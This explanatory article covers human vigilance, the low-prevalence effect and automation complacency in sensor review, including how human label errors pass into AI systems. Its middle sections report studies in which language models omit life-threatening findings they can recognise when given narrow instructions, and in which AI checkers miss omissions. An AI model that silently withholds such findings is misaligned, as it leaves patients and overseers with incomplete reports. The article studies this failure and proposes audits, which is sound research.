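# Human oversight and automation complacency in AI-assisted sensor review

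## What sensor review is and why people miss rare events

Sensor review means searching images, video, sound or other sensor records for events that need action. Airport security officers review X-ray images of bags, radiologists review mammograms, and naval crews review sonar displays. Nearly everything they look at is harmless. In many of these jobs, software now marks suspicious items or clears harmless ones, and a person checks the result. The check's usefulness depends partly on the software, but also on the person, and people are poor at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists have measured this weakness since the 1940s and still disagree about its causes.

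### One screener and a thousand bags

A screener at a European airport looks at an X-ray image of each bag and decides whether to let it through or have a colleague open it. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains why the task is hard. The list of prohibited items is long and changes as new threats emerge. Guns, knives and home-made bombs come in many shapes and materials, ordinary belongings overlap them in the image, and one bag can hold several prohibited items. Under EU rules, screeners may do this for up to 20 minutes at a time and must then take a ten-minute break or move to another post at the checkpoint.

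The *target* is whatever the screener is looking for, and *prevalence* is the share of reviewed items that contain one. Prevalence is very low for real weapons. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of one gun per 116,394 airport screenings. Flagging a bag that contains a target is a *hit*, and letting it through is a *miss*. Flagging a harmless bag is a *false alarm*, and letting it through is a *correct rejection*. The invented counts below describe two screeners who each inspect the same 1,000 bags, 20 of which contain a target. This prevalence of 2% is far above the real one.

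| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 | 14 |
| Misses | 4 | 6 |
| False alarms | 98 | 54 |
| Correct rejections | 882 | 926 |
| Miss rate (misses ÷ bags with a target) | 20% | 30% |
| False alarm rate (false alarms ÷ harmless bags) | 10% | 5.5% |
| Positive predictive value (hits ÷ all alarms) | 14% | 21% |

Screener A catches two more targets than B and makes a colleague open 44 more harmless bags. On the miss rate alone, A looks more able. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical account of such decisions, leads to a different answer. It supposes that every image gives the viewer some quantity of evidence for a target. Harmless bags mostly yield little and bags with targets mostly yield more, but the two bell curves overlap, so no cut-off sorts the bags perfectly. The viewer's cut-off is the *decision criterion*: above it the viewer flags the bag, below it the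 bag goes through. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Both quantities follow from the counts:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For A, *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. For B, it is 0.52 + 1.60 = 2.12. The two screeners can therefore tell a dangerous bag from a harmless one equally well. They differ in the criterion *c*, which is 0.22 for A and 0.54 for B, so B needs more evidence before calling a colleague over. This difference matters at a checkpoint because a screener who cannot recognise a bomb needs training, while one who sets the bar too high needs different instructions.

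The tie depends on an assumption, though. *d′* takes the two curves to be equally wide, and for X-ray images they seem not to be: bags with targets vary more. Buser therefore prefers a related measure,

*dₐ* = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [z(hit rate) − *s* × z(false alarm rate)],

with a slope *s* of about 0.6. On that measure A scores 1.95 and B only 1.80. This is more than a technicality. Judged by *d′*, the professional screeners in Buser's laboratory study were better at detection when threats were rarer, which is hard to believe of people who were also working faster. Any claim that some change in conditions "only moved the criterion" hangs on the choice of measure, and much of the research on rare targets uses *d′*.

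### Mackworth's clock

Radar operators in the Second World War watched for hours for faint, rare signals, and they missed some of them. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, reproduced the problem with a blank clock face. Its single hand moved in small equal steps and occasionally made a longer jump, which the watcher had to report. Each session lasted two hours. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) summarise the results, which Mackworth published in 1948, in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*. His Royal Air Force operators began to miss more of the jumps after 10 to 15 minutes, and their performance was at its lowest after half an hour. Short breaks restored it and a small dose of amphetamine helped, but a second duty, such as listening for a telephone call, made it worse.

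People become worse at detecting events the longer they spend on a monitoring task. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement* and have found it in many laboratories, but it is much less certain whether it affects sensor review to the same degree.

Speed and colleagues doubt that the clock test is the right model for US airport X-ray screening. They point to a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 vigilance studies in which no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds. A watcher who looks away can miss such a signal permanently, whereas a bag stays on the screen until the officer advances the belt, and the officer can also reverse it. They report that performance in such inspection tasks sometimes declines within 15 minutes, sometimes much later and sometimes not at all. They could not establish where the US limit of 30 minutes at the X-ray monitor came from.

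Buser tested this with 71 professional screeners, who inspected images for an hour on two separate days. Some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the others worked straight through. Sensitivity, measured as *dₐ*, did not fall over the hour in either group; it rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. Breaks made no difference to detection, although the screeners who went without them reported more distress. The screeners' criterion for flagging a bag did change. From the first 20 minutes to the second, they became less willing to flag a bag on the day when one bag in eight held a threat, and more willing on the day when half did.

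Threats in a laboratory test are harmless, and a threat in one bag in eight is not rare. Buser's four-month field study at an international airport addresses part of that objection. Twenty-two screeners worked from a remote room for up to an hour at a time. They completed 1,170 sessions and screened about 250,000 bags. A system that projects pictures of fictional threats into images of real bags supplied some 6,000 known targets. The hit rate fell during a session when bags came quickly, but held steady at a low or average pace. At every pace, the screeners decided a little faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search as the session went on. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez also found that the decline depended on pace. The hit rate fell by two percentage points within half-hour sessions, but only when screeners saw more than 5.4 images a minute.

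In classic vigilance tasks, people miss more, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly as they tire. The airport screeners instead sped up and flagged less of everything, which Buser reads as a way of saving effort rather than a loss of the ability to see. However, the screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and on average they stopped after 35 minutes. The later data therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt fresh, which makes performance late in a session look better than it would if everyone had continued. The data fit Buser's suggestion that airports might extend sessions to 30 or 40 minutes, but they are not good evidence for a compulsory hour. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites research suggesting that performance may not decline over time at all in clinical mammography,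 where finding signs of cancer is its own motivation.

### When targets become rare

On present evidence, prevalence (how often targets appear) matters more than time on task. Most of the later work builds on an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, in which volunteers searched displays somewhat like those at a baggage checkpoint. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. The rare targets were no harder to see, and the volunteers could look for as long as they liked. This rise in the miss rate when targets become rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

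Training does not eliminate the prevalence effect. Buser's professionals had lower hit and false alarm rates when one bag in eight held a threat than when half did. Buser had told them the prevalence in advance, but the gap in false alarm rates still widened during the session, so searching the bags seems to have influenced them more than being told the prevalence. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports a similar result for newly trained airport officers. They searched five sets of bags and did better on the fourth, the only one with many threats. The improvement carried over into the fifth. Neither experiment gives a miss rate for a working checkpoint, where guns are thousands of times rarer than any target in Buser's laboratory.

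Data from a baggage-search game come closer to such low rates. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found 27% of those and 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The players were not officers and faced no consequences for missing an item. Still, they seem to have adjusted to the frequency of each kind of item, so a fairly high overall prevalence may not keep people from missing the rarest kinds. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, draws a parallel with mammography, where cancer is rare and any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer.

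*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women. In the one direct test with radiologists, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) inserted 100 past cases, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary screening work of an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

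The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic but only 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. The cases included marks from a computer-aided detection program, so machine assistance of that generation did not eliminate the difference in missed cancers.

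Evans and colleagues concede that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Readers in the laboratory knew that they were in a study, but this could explain the gap only if radiologists were more careful with a test than with patients, which seems unlikely. The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction, because each case in the clinic got a single reading, from whichever radiologist was on duty.

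An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues had found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy, and for some years this was taken as evidence that the prevalence effect did not apply to medicine. The two findings are compatible because Gur's measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every possible decision criterion. A reader who only becomes stricter about reporting cancer misses more cancers but stays on the same curve, so the area does not change. When Gur's group reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence.

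### Why the misses rise

The usual explanation, from a 2010 paper by Wolfe and Van Wert, is that after a long run of empty images, searchers give up sooner (a lower *quitting threshold*) and demand more evidence before they call an object a target. Cox (2026) still gives this as the standard interpretation in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. Eye-tracking supports both parts of the explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare. In an experiment by Peltier and Becker at 10% prevalence, searchers had never looked at the target in 76% of the misses, and had looked at it and rejected it in the rest.

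Fleck and Mitroff proposed a more mundane explanation, that people may notice the rare target but only after they have pressed "absent". They asked 20 young adults to find tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half had an extra key for reversing their previous answer. At 2% prevalence, the group without the key missed 31% of targets. The group with it missed 27% at first and 10% after corrections, which was no more than they missed at 10% prevalence.

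That is a large effect from one key, and any fast review task should have such a key. But in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that searchers frequently missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Answers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment also took less than three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff thought that slips of the finger were unlikely to explain misses in radiology. Relying on Gur's null result, they suspected that low prevalence did not cause those misses either, but the later clinical experiment of Evans and colleagues is evidence against that view. Haste alone does not seem to explain the prevalence effect, since, as Kunar and colleagues note, slowing people down has done little to reduce it.

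Early quitting is also harder to apply to video, radar and sonar, because the display keeps moving and the watcher responds only on seeing something, without having to decide when to stop searching an image. If quitting caused most of the misses, the low-prevalence effect should shrink in such tasks. Becker and colleagues tested this online by asking participants to look for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. Some people saw still shapes that were replaced by a new set every six seconds, while others watched shapes drift across the screen without interruption for 24 minutes. Targets appeared in either 40% or 10% of the six-second periods.

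Across displays of still and moving shapes, detection fell from 48.4% to 43.5% when targets became rarer, with no sign that the drop differed between the two. In a second experiment, people looked for two letters at once, one common and one rare, and half the displays contained a target. They found the common letter 41.4% of the time it appeared and the rare one 36.8% of the time. Quitting the search early should have reduced detection of both letters equally, so it would not explain this difference.

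Becker and colleagues conclude that people miss rare targets because they fail to attend to them. On their account, the visual system gives each object in view a level of activation, based on how conspicuous it is and how closely it resembles the target, and people examine only the objects above a certain threshold. The threshold rises when targets are rare, so a target can move past without the watcher ever examining it. In a still image, the higher threshold leaves fewer objects to examine and the search ends sooner, so quitting early would be a result of the higher threshold rather than the cause of the misses.

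The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The experiments had no eye-tracking, so nobody knows which objects people looked at, or whether they were looking at the screen. A stricter criterion for each object would also produce misses in a moving display. Becker and colleagues accept that this happens, but cite Peltier and Becker's work with still images to argue that it cannot explain all the misses. The drop of about five percentage points is also modest, as might be expected when "rare" means one period in ten.

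For anyone planning the review of live video, two of their observations matter more than the theory. People found only 37% of rare moving targets in the first experiment and 33% in the second. The targets they found clustered in the upper middle of the screen, as if people had fixed their gaze there and waited for things to come by. Overall, people had fewer hits with moving displays than with still ones, but also far fewer false alarms (1.6% against 18.7% in the first experiment), so part of the shortfall reflects a stricter criterion for reporting a target rather than poorer sight.

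### What automation leaves to the person

Giving a screener an alarm program changes the job and adds new ways to fail at it. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. A screener who seldom rechecks a program that misses a fifth of all knives is complacent, but seldom rechecking a program that is almost never wrong may be a sensible use of time. *Automation bias* means making a wrong decision by following a machine's bad advice, or by missing something it failed to flag, even though the evidence was visible.

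A screener makes an error of *commission* by acting on a false alarm, such as sending a bag for a search because the program labelled a hair dryer a gun, even though the image clearly shows a hair dryer. A screener makes an error of *omission* by missing a threat the program didn't mark, such as a knife in plain view. Behind these errors are what researchers call *compliance*, which is acting on the program's alarms, and *reliance*, which is treating the absence of an alarm as an all-clear. Both are reasonable up to a point, since a program that nobody complied with or relied on would be useless.

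Errors of omission are hard to diagnose. A screener who misses a knife that the program didn't mark may have trusted the program too much, or may have missed it because knives are rare. Researchers can separate the two causes only by comparing how screeners do on the same bags with and without the program. The causes can also reinforce each other. If a program reliably removes 18 of the 20 dangerous bags in the invented example, only about 0.2% of the bags left to search are dangerous, instead of 2%.

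Lisanne Bainbridge, a British cognitive psychologist, described the general form of this problem in industrial control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation may expand the difficulties with human operators rather than remove them. The automatic system does the routine work, while the operator has to watch it and take over when something goes wrong. This leaves the operator with the kind of monitoring that people do worst. Drawing on Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that nobody, however keen, can keep a proper watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens (quoted in *Ironies of automation*, a 2020 blog post about the paper). An automatic alarm does not solve the problem, because someone must notice when the alarm fails. Taking over is also difficult, because the operator now has few chances to practise the skills it requires.

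The half-hour limit is too strong as a general claim about sensor review. Buser's laboratory screeners kept their sensitivity for an hour, but they had to give an answer on every bag and worked at their own pace. Bainbridge's operator has no decision to make until a fault occurs. Bainbridge contrasts leaving people responsible for abnormal conditions with keeping them involved in decisions as the process runs, and AI-assisted review can be set up either way.

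A reviewer may *approve each decision*, so nothing happens to a bag, scan or video clip until a person has looked at it and responded. The main human weaknesses are then the low-prevalence effect and the tendency to follow the machine's advice. Or a reviewer may *supervise a stream of decisions*, where the machine acts by itself and the person steps in only if they see something wrong. This resembles Mackworth's clock, because signals pass and most of them need no response. Nobody can tell from a record of the shift whether a reviewer looked and agreed or did not look. The low-prevalence effect also applies here, if Becker and colleagues are right that it persists in moving displays.

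A reviewer's job can shift from approving decisions to supervising a machine without anyone redesigning it. For example, a reviewer may have to click "agree" several hundred times an hour on a screen where the machine's answer is already filled in. The reviewer formally approves each decision, but the machine sets the pace, and each click is evidence only that someone was present.

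## Checking which human errors the machine repeats

A human check helps most when the person and the machine make different mistakes. But much sensor-review software is trained on human decisions, so it may miss the same tumours and knives that people miss. An operator can check for this before the system goes into use by examining the training labels and the system's instructions.

### Misses in the training labels

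Most image-recognition software learns from thousands of images that people have labelled as containing a target or not. A training program adjusts the software until its answers match the labels. When a labeller overlooks a tumour, the image enters the training set as an example of healthy tissue. A few random mistakes of this kind do little harm, because correct labels on similar images outweigh them. But if labellers keep overlooking the same faint kind of tumour, the software learns to treat that kind as healthy.

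Labelling is also a search for rare events, so the low-prevalence effect (more misses when targets are rare) should appear there too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using data from an earlier experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and other cells. Specialists in blood pathology had supplied the correct answers. One group of students worked through sets in which 10% of the cells were blasts. Although they had practised with feedback and knew the percentage, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

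Labelling companies usually ask several people about each image and take the majority answer, in the hope that individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose that seven people label an image containing a target, that each of them misses it with probability *m*, and that their errors are independent. The majority misses the target if at least four of the seven do:

P(majority misses) = Σ C(7, *k*) × *m*ᵏ × (1 − *m*)⁷⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 4, 5, 6, 7

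Here C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of seven. For a miss rate of 35%, the four terms are 14.4%, 4.7%, 0.8% and 0.1%, so the majority misses about 20% of targets. For the students' miss rate of 51.1%, the majority misses about 52%. Voting makes the more likely answer still more likely, so it increases misses once people miss more than half the targets. Epping and colleagues found that combining more of the students' answers per image raised the miss rate at 10% prevalence but lowered it at 25% and 50%.

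Even the improvement from 35% to 20% assumes that all targets are equally hard. Suppose instead that each labeller misses 10% of the easy half of the targets and 60% of the hard half, which still averages 35%. A majority vote of seven labellers then misses almost none of the easy targets but 71% of the hard ones, or 36% overall. The six extra labellers have not lowered the overall miss rate, and nearly all the remaining misses are hard targets. Software learns this kind of consistent error most readily.

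### What a field experiment changed

Epping and colleagues then tried to reduce the misses in an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. A third of the images in each contest had known answers. Labellers learned at once whether they had got these right, and their scores on them decided the prizes. The other two thirds supposedly needed labels, and 20% of those showed blasts. The 290 participants were divided into four groups by the share of known-answer images that showed blasts (20% or 50%) and by how they answered (yes or no, or a slider for the probability of a blast).

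When only 20% of the known-answer images showed blasts, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image reduced the miss rate to 28%. If the labellers' errors had been independent, the combined answers would have missed 17–27% of the blasts, so the errors seem to have overlapped somewhat.

*Balanced feedback*, in which half the known-answer images showed blasts, reduced misses and increased false alarms. Every group had the same unlabeled images to judge, so the practice items alone had changed how people judged them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people shifted further toward a stricter criterion for rare targets when they received feedback after every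 trial. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms a "no". The size of the shift is uncertain because small studies reported the largest shifts. Withholding feedback is not enough either, since the students received none during the main task and missed half the blasts.

*Probability answers* also reduced the misses in the combined labels. A labeller who sees a 40% chance of a blast has to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, so the data doesn't record the doubt. If five labellers say 40% and four say 90%, the majority verdict is "no blast", but the average probability is 62%.

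The third measure was *recalibration*, which corrects stated probabilities against images with known answers. The formula works on the logarithm of the odds:

ln[*f*(*p*) ÷ (1 − *f*(*p*))] = α × ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] + β

The stated probability is *p* and the corrected one is *f*(*p*). A positive β raises every answer, which helps when people underestimate the chance of a target. An α above 1 pushes answers towards 0% or 100%. With α = 2 and β = 0, for example, 20% becomes about 6% and 80% becomes about 94%. An α between 0 and 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling answers closer together. A computer finds the α and β that best fit the known answers and applies them to the remaining images.

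Epping and colleagues first fitted a separate correction for each labeller. In the group whose feedback contained few blasts, this raised the individual miss rate to 58%, and averaging nine corrected answers barely helped. This is probably because a labeller with limited skill who knows that only one cell in five is a blast should seldom be more than 50% sure that a given cell is one. The corrected answers were more accurate as probabilities, but they put most of the real blasts below the 50% cut-off. About three quarters of the images with an average corrected answer between 29% and 43% were blasts.

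A second correction, fitted to the averages instead of to individuals, cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. To illustrate with invented values, if α = 4 and β = 3.4, an average of 36% becomes 75%, while an average of 10% falls below 1%. This correction never changes the order of the images, so for yes-or-no labels it only moves the cut-off for a blast, in this example from 50% to about 30%. The right cut-off can be found from the known answers. An operation that already collects probabilities could therefore get much of the benefit without any new labelling.

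Individual correction can help in some cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, applied it to image sets in which about half the cells were blasts. It raised the accuracy of labels combined from nine answers from 76.6% to 81.3%, mainly by reducing the influence of overconfident people. Six known answers per labeller were enough for most of the gain. Together, the two results suggest correcting the combined answers whenever targets are rare, whether or not individual answers are also corrected.

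### What the networks inherited

Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each version of the field labels to see how much of this error the networks would repeat. They tested the networks against the correct answers on images left out of training. The low-prevalence feedback group missed 28% of blasts, and networks trained on its yes-or-no labels missed 24%. Of the networks trained on that group's labels, those given the fully recalibrated version missed the fewest.

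The networks therefore inherited most of the misses. In the companion experiment with balanced images, networks trained on labels that were 73.5% accurate reached 81.1% accuracy on new images. A network can be more accurate than its labels because it learns patterns that hold across many images, and a labeller's momentary lapses don't follow a pattern. But it can also learn a labeller's consistent preference for "no", and the drop from 28% to 24% indicates that training alone may do little to correct this.

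These results cover one kind of cell and come from people who chose to enter the contests. The 20% prevalence is also far higher than that of cancers in screening or guns in bags. More importantly, the method relies on specialists for the correct answers. If specialists overlook a kind of target, the labels on the known-answer images omit it too, and recalibration cannot reveal the omission.

Medical datasets often have this problem on a large scale. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a widely used program that labels 14 findings from radiologists' written reports. If a radiologist overlooks a finding, it is not in the report, so the program cannot label it. The review warns that models can learn a dataset's mistakes and still score well against its flawed labels. If the test images come from the same source as the training images,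 a tumour that the radiologist overlooked but the software detects is counted as a false alarm.

### When the instruction is too narrow

Good labels do not help if the instruction tells the machine to look for only one thing. Many newer systems are general-purpose models that receive their task in words, such as "assess the nodule in this scan". Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether such an instruction stops a model from mentioning other dangers that it is capable of reporting. The title refers to inattentional blindness, people's failure to notice something conspicuous while they concentrate on a task. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla that the experimenters had pasted into it.

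Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest images. Each described a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as air trapped around a lung under pressure. Every model received the same descriptions with three different instructions: to report all clinically significant findings, to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, or to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the danger. Shin repeated the test on 24 of the descriptions with three companies' flagship models, whose results are in the last three rows below.

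| Model | All significant findings | Detailed nodule work-up | Only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0–9% | 0–9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 83–96% | 83–96% |

For Gemini and Opus, Shin gives one range covering both narrow instructions. The GPT-5 figures are less certain than they look, because the model often used up the permitted length on reasoning and returned an empty answer. That left nine usable pairs of answers for the work-up and 21 for the nodule-only instruction.

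The open instruction is the control. All seven models nearly always reported the danger when asked for everything, so their omissions under the other instructions cannot come from an inability to recognise it. They also did the tasks they were given. When Shin reran the work-up test, GPT-4o left out the danger in 80% of cases but completed 88% of the work-ups, so it would have scored well on a test of nodule assessment.

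One objection is that the models merely followed instructions. Shin replies that the radiologists did too, since the experiment produced their blindness by having them look for nodules. The parallel with people is fair, but the reply is less convincing for the nodule-only instruction, where a model that leaves out the danger is simply obeying and a score of 0% is unsurprising. The work-up instruction is a better test because it did not forbid anything, and a doctor who asked for a nodule work-up would certainly want to hear about a collapsing lung. Whether the model "noticed" the danger matters little to the operator, because the reviewer never hears of it either way.

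The omission is avoidable, since Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger in 96% of cases even when it was told not to mention it and that any mention would count as a failure. Shin suspects that developers balance obedience against safety warnings differently during training. Model size does not explain the differences, as GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version.

The form of the answer also seems to matter. In another test, answers to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the danger. With three questions, answers were longer and 88% of Claude Haiku's mentioned the danger, though still none from the OpenAI models did. Sensor-review software often requires a single verdict or score, and a yes-or-no field has no room for an unrequested finding.

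### How far the constructed cases carry

In Shin's main test, the models read a written description of a scan instead of looking at one. The description stated the danger outright, whereas a real reviewer or image model must first find it in the picture. Shin also ran a test with 12 chest pictures that had a star or a faint disc pasted on. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count ribs, but mentioned it 96% of the time when asked to describe everything. For Claude Sonnet, the rates were 54% and 88%. But a yellow star on a lung is not a medical finding, two of the 12 pictures were duplicates, and two were not X-rays.

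The scoring may have exaggerated the effect somewhat. In the main tests, the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could have missed a warning at the end of a long work-up. When Shin had judges read full answers three weeks later, the two OpenAI models' reporting rates were 19–20%, up from 8–9%. The gap was still very large. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios with hazards such as a child entering the road. Models asked about the car ahead mentioned the hazard in 58–97% of cases. In a pilot with real chest X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked openly but omitted it when counting ribs. Shin could not reliably quantify the pilot's results because the judges disagreed about the findings and some models refused to answer.

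Other tests found similar lapses, but their explanations differ. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested six models that handle images and text. The models often failed to raise a hidden problem with a request, even though they could recognise it when asked directly, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to comply with the user. *MixRea* (2026), a set of 2,246 multiple-choice questions with both obvious and subtle clues, instead attributes most of the lapses to a limited ability to combine information from several sources. The cause matters because a better instruction can help with excessive compliance but may not help a model that fails to connect the clues. Shin's control makes compliance the more likely cause in the chest cases.

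Evidence on the newest models comes from a different kind of task. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous requests in chat and in a robot simulator, and examined the cases in which they acted unsafely. The models failed to mention the hazard in 3% of the unsafe chat cases and 32% of the unsafe robot cases. Claude Fable 5.2 mentioned it in all but one of its unsafe cases. Part of the difference between chat and simulator arises because the scorers saw less of the models' output in the simulator. The danger was in the request itself rather than unrelated to it and in the background, so the results are of little use for understanding sensor review, except to show that models still vary a great deal.

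### Adding a second, open-ended check

Shin also tested a remedy. GPT-4o mini first wrote narrow reports on 24 chest descriptions and mentioned none of the dangers. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each description with its report and told it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It flagged all 24. On 24 similar descriptions without a danger, it raised three false alerts, a rate of about 12%. These concerned the advice about the nodule or harmless details missing from the report, and none involved an invented acute finding.

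Catching all 24 omissions is a good result, but the test was small. A checker that catches only 86% of omissions would still get a perfect score about one time in 40. The false alert rate should also be measured in a larger test, because one false alert for every eight clean items would overwhelm most screening operations.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked language models to check notes on medical consultations against the transcripts. They tested eight checker designs on pairs of notes, one intact and one with a single fact added, altered or removed. The checkers scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question or having several checkers vote did not solve the problem.

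The two results probably differ because of what was missing. Shin's reports covered a nodule but left out a life-threatening condition, an omission that stands out in a short description. Fox and colleagues removed one fact from a note that already contained dozens, and an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to look for. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each against the note. Even so, the better of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the intact ones. A second check should therefore work through a list of important dangers, then end with an open question about anything the list does not cover.

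### Where human and machine searches differ

Human misses can pass to a machine through labels and instructions, but people and machines may also independently make errors on the same images. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave identical displays to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models, which had to decide whether a solid yellow square or cube was present among as many as 256 shapes. In some displays, the target was easy to find because everything else was blue. In others, no single feature distinguished it, so the searcher had to combine colour, shape and texture. Across 18 types of display, the rank correlation between human and model error rates was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order of difficulty.

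That figure compares average error rates for types of display, so it does not show that people and models failed on the same images. Two searchers could find exactly the same types hard and still miss different targets within each type, in which case a second look would be very useful.

People and the models also made different kinds of error. People took longer over displays without a target and were more accurate on them than on displays with one. The models could not take longer, since they gave a single immediate answer, and on hard displays they tended to favour one response. They missed up to 79% of targets in the hardest three-dimensional displays. In a simpler mixture of shapes, they reported a target in more than half of the largest displays that had none. People did better near the centre of the screen, but the models' errors hardly depended on position. This could make a machine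 useful for live video, where Becker and colleagues found that people's detections clustered in the upper middle of the screen.

Stronger models have overcome some of these difficulties. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters on display, GPT-4o and o4-mini were right about half the time, and their errors were mostly missed targets. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time, and they also counted up to four targets with at least 97% accuracy. People who have found one target tend to miss the next, a common error in radiology and baggage screening, but these two models showed no sign of it.

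However, Claude Opus 4.8 failed on a task that people find easy. When asked whether a display of upright bars contained a tilted one, it wrongly answered "yes" for 49 of 100 displays that had none. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the same displays but used far more reasoning. A model can be excellent at a hard search and do no better than chance on a trivial one, which nobody would predict from human performance.

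Wick showed the models plain letters and bars, with a target in half of the displays, and sent each display as a separate request. When each image is a separate request, a long run of empty images cannot make a model less willing to report a target, as it does with a person. If such a model under-reports rare targets, the causes to investigate are its training and its instruction.

In breast screening, readers share some misses but not others. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either an AI system or human readers had missed, but not both. The median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the humans missed, so the humans had overlooked some fairly large tumours that the AI found. The study included only cancers missed by one side, so it cannot show how many were missed by both. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched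 double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers. The first reader had also missed 32 of these, and the AI had flagged the other 13, but the second reader dismissed the flags. The 32 shared misses might reflect tumours that are nearly invisible to anyone, or a second reader who relaxed after a clear first result, and the counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

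### An audit before the machine goes into use

The audit needs *confirmed targets*, which are known to be present whether or not anyone saw them in the image, such as cancers confirmed by a later biopsy, weapons packed by testers, or defects found when an engineer took the part apart. Rereading cleared images at random is too slow. If 0.3% of scans contain cancer and readers miss 30% of those, a thousand scans yield about one missed cancer, and collecting 30 would mean rereading about 33,000 scans. Rereading only the images that the machine flags is quicker, but it leaves out every target that both the machine and the labeller missed.

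1. **Check the labels.** Find out who or what produced them, how common targets were in the labelling work, and what feedback the labellers got. Then mix confirmed targets into the labelling stream at the normal working rate, without announcing them. Keep these apart from the feedback images, which can contain many more targets. Calculate the miss rate for each type of target, both for individual labellers and for the combined labels. If individuals miss more than half of some type, more votes will make matters worse, so collect probabilities and recalibrate the combined answers, or pass that type to specialists.

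2. **Compare the machine's misses with the labellers'.** Run the machine on confirmed targets that played no part in its training, and calculate its miss rate separately for those that people had found and those that people had missed. If it misses 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, it is mostly failing where people fail. Similar rates in both groups mean that a person and the machine can cover for each other.

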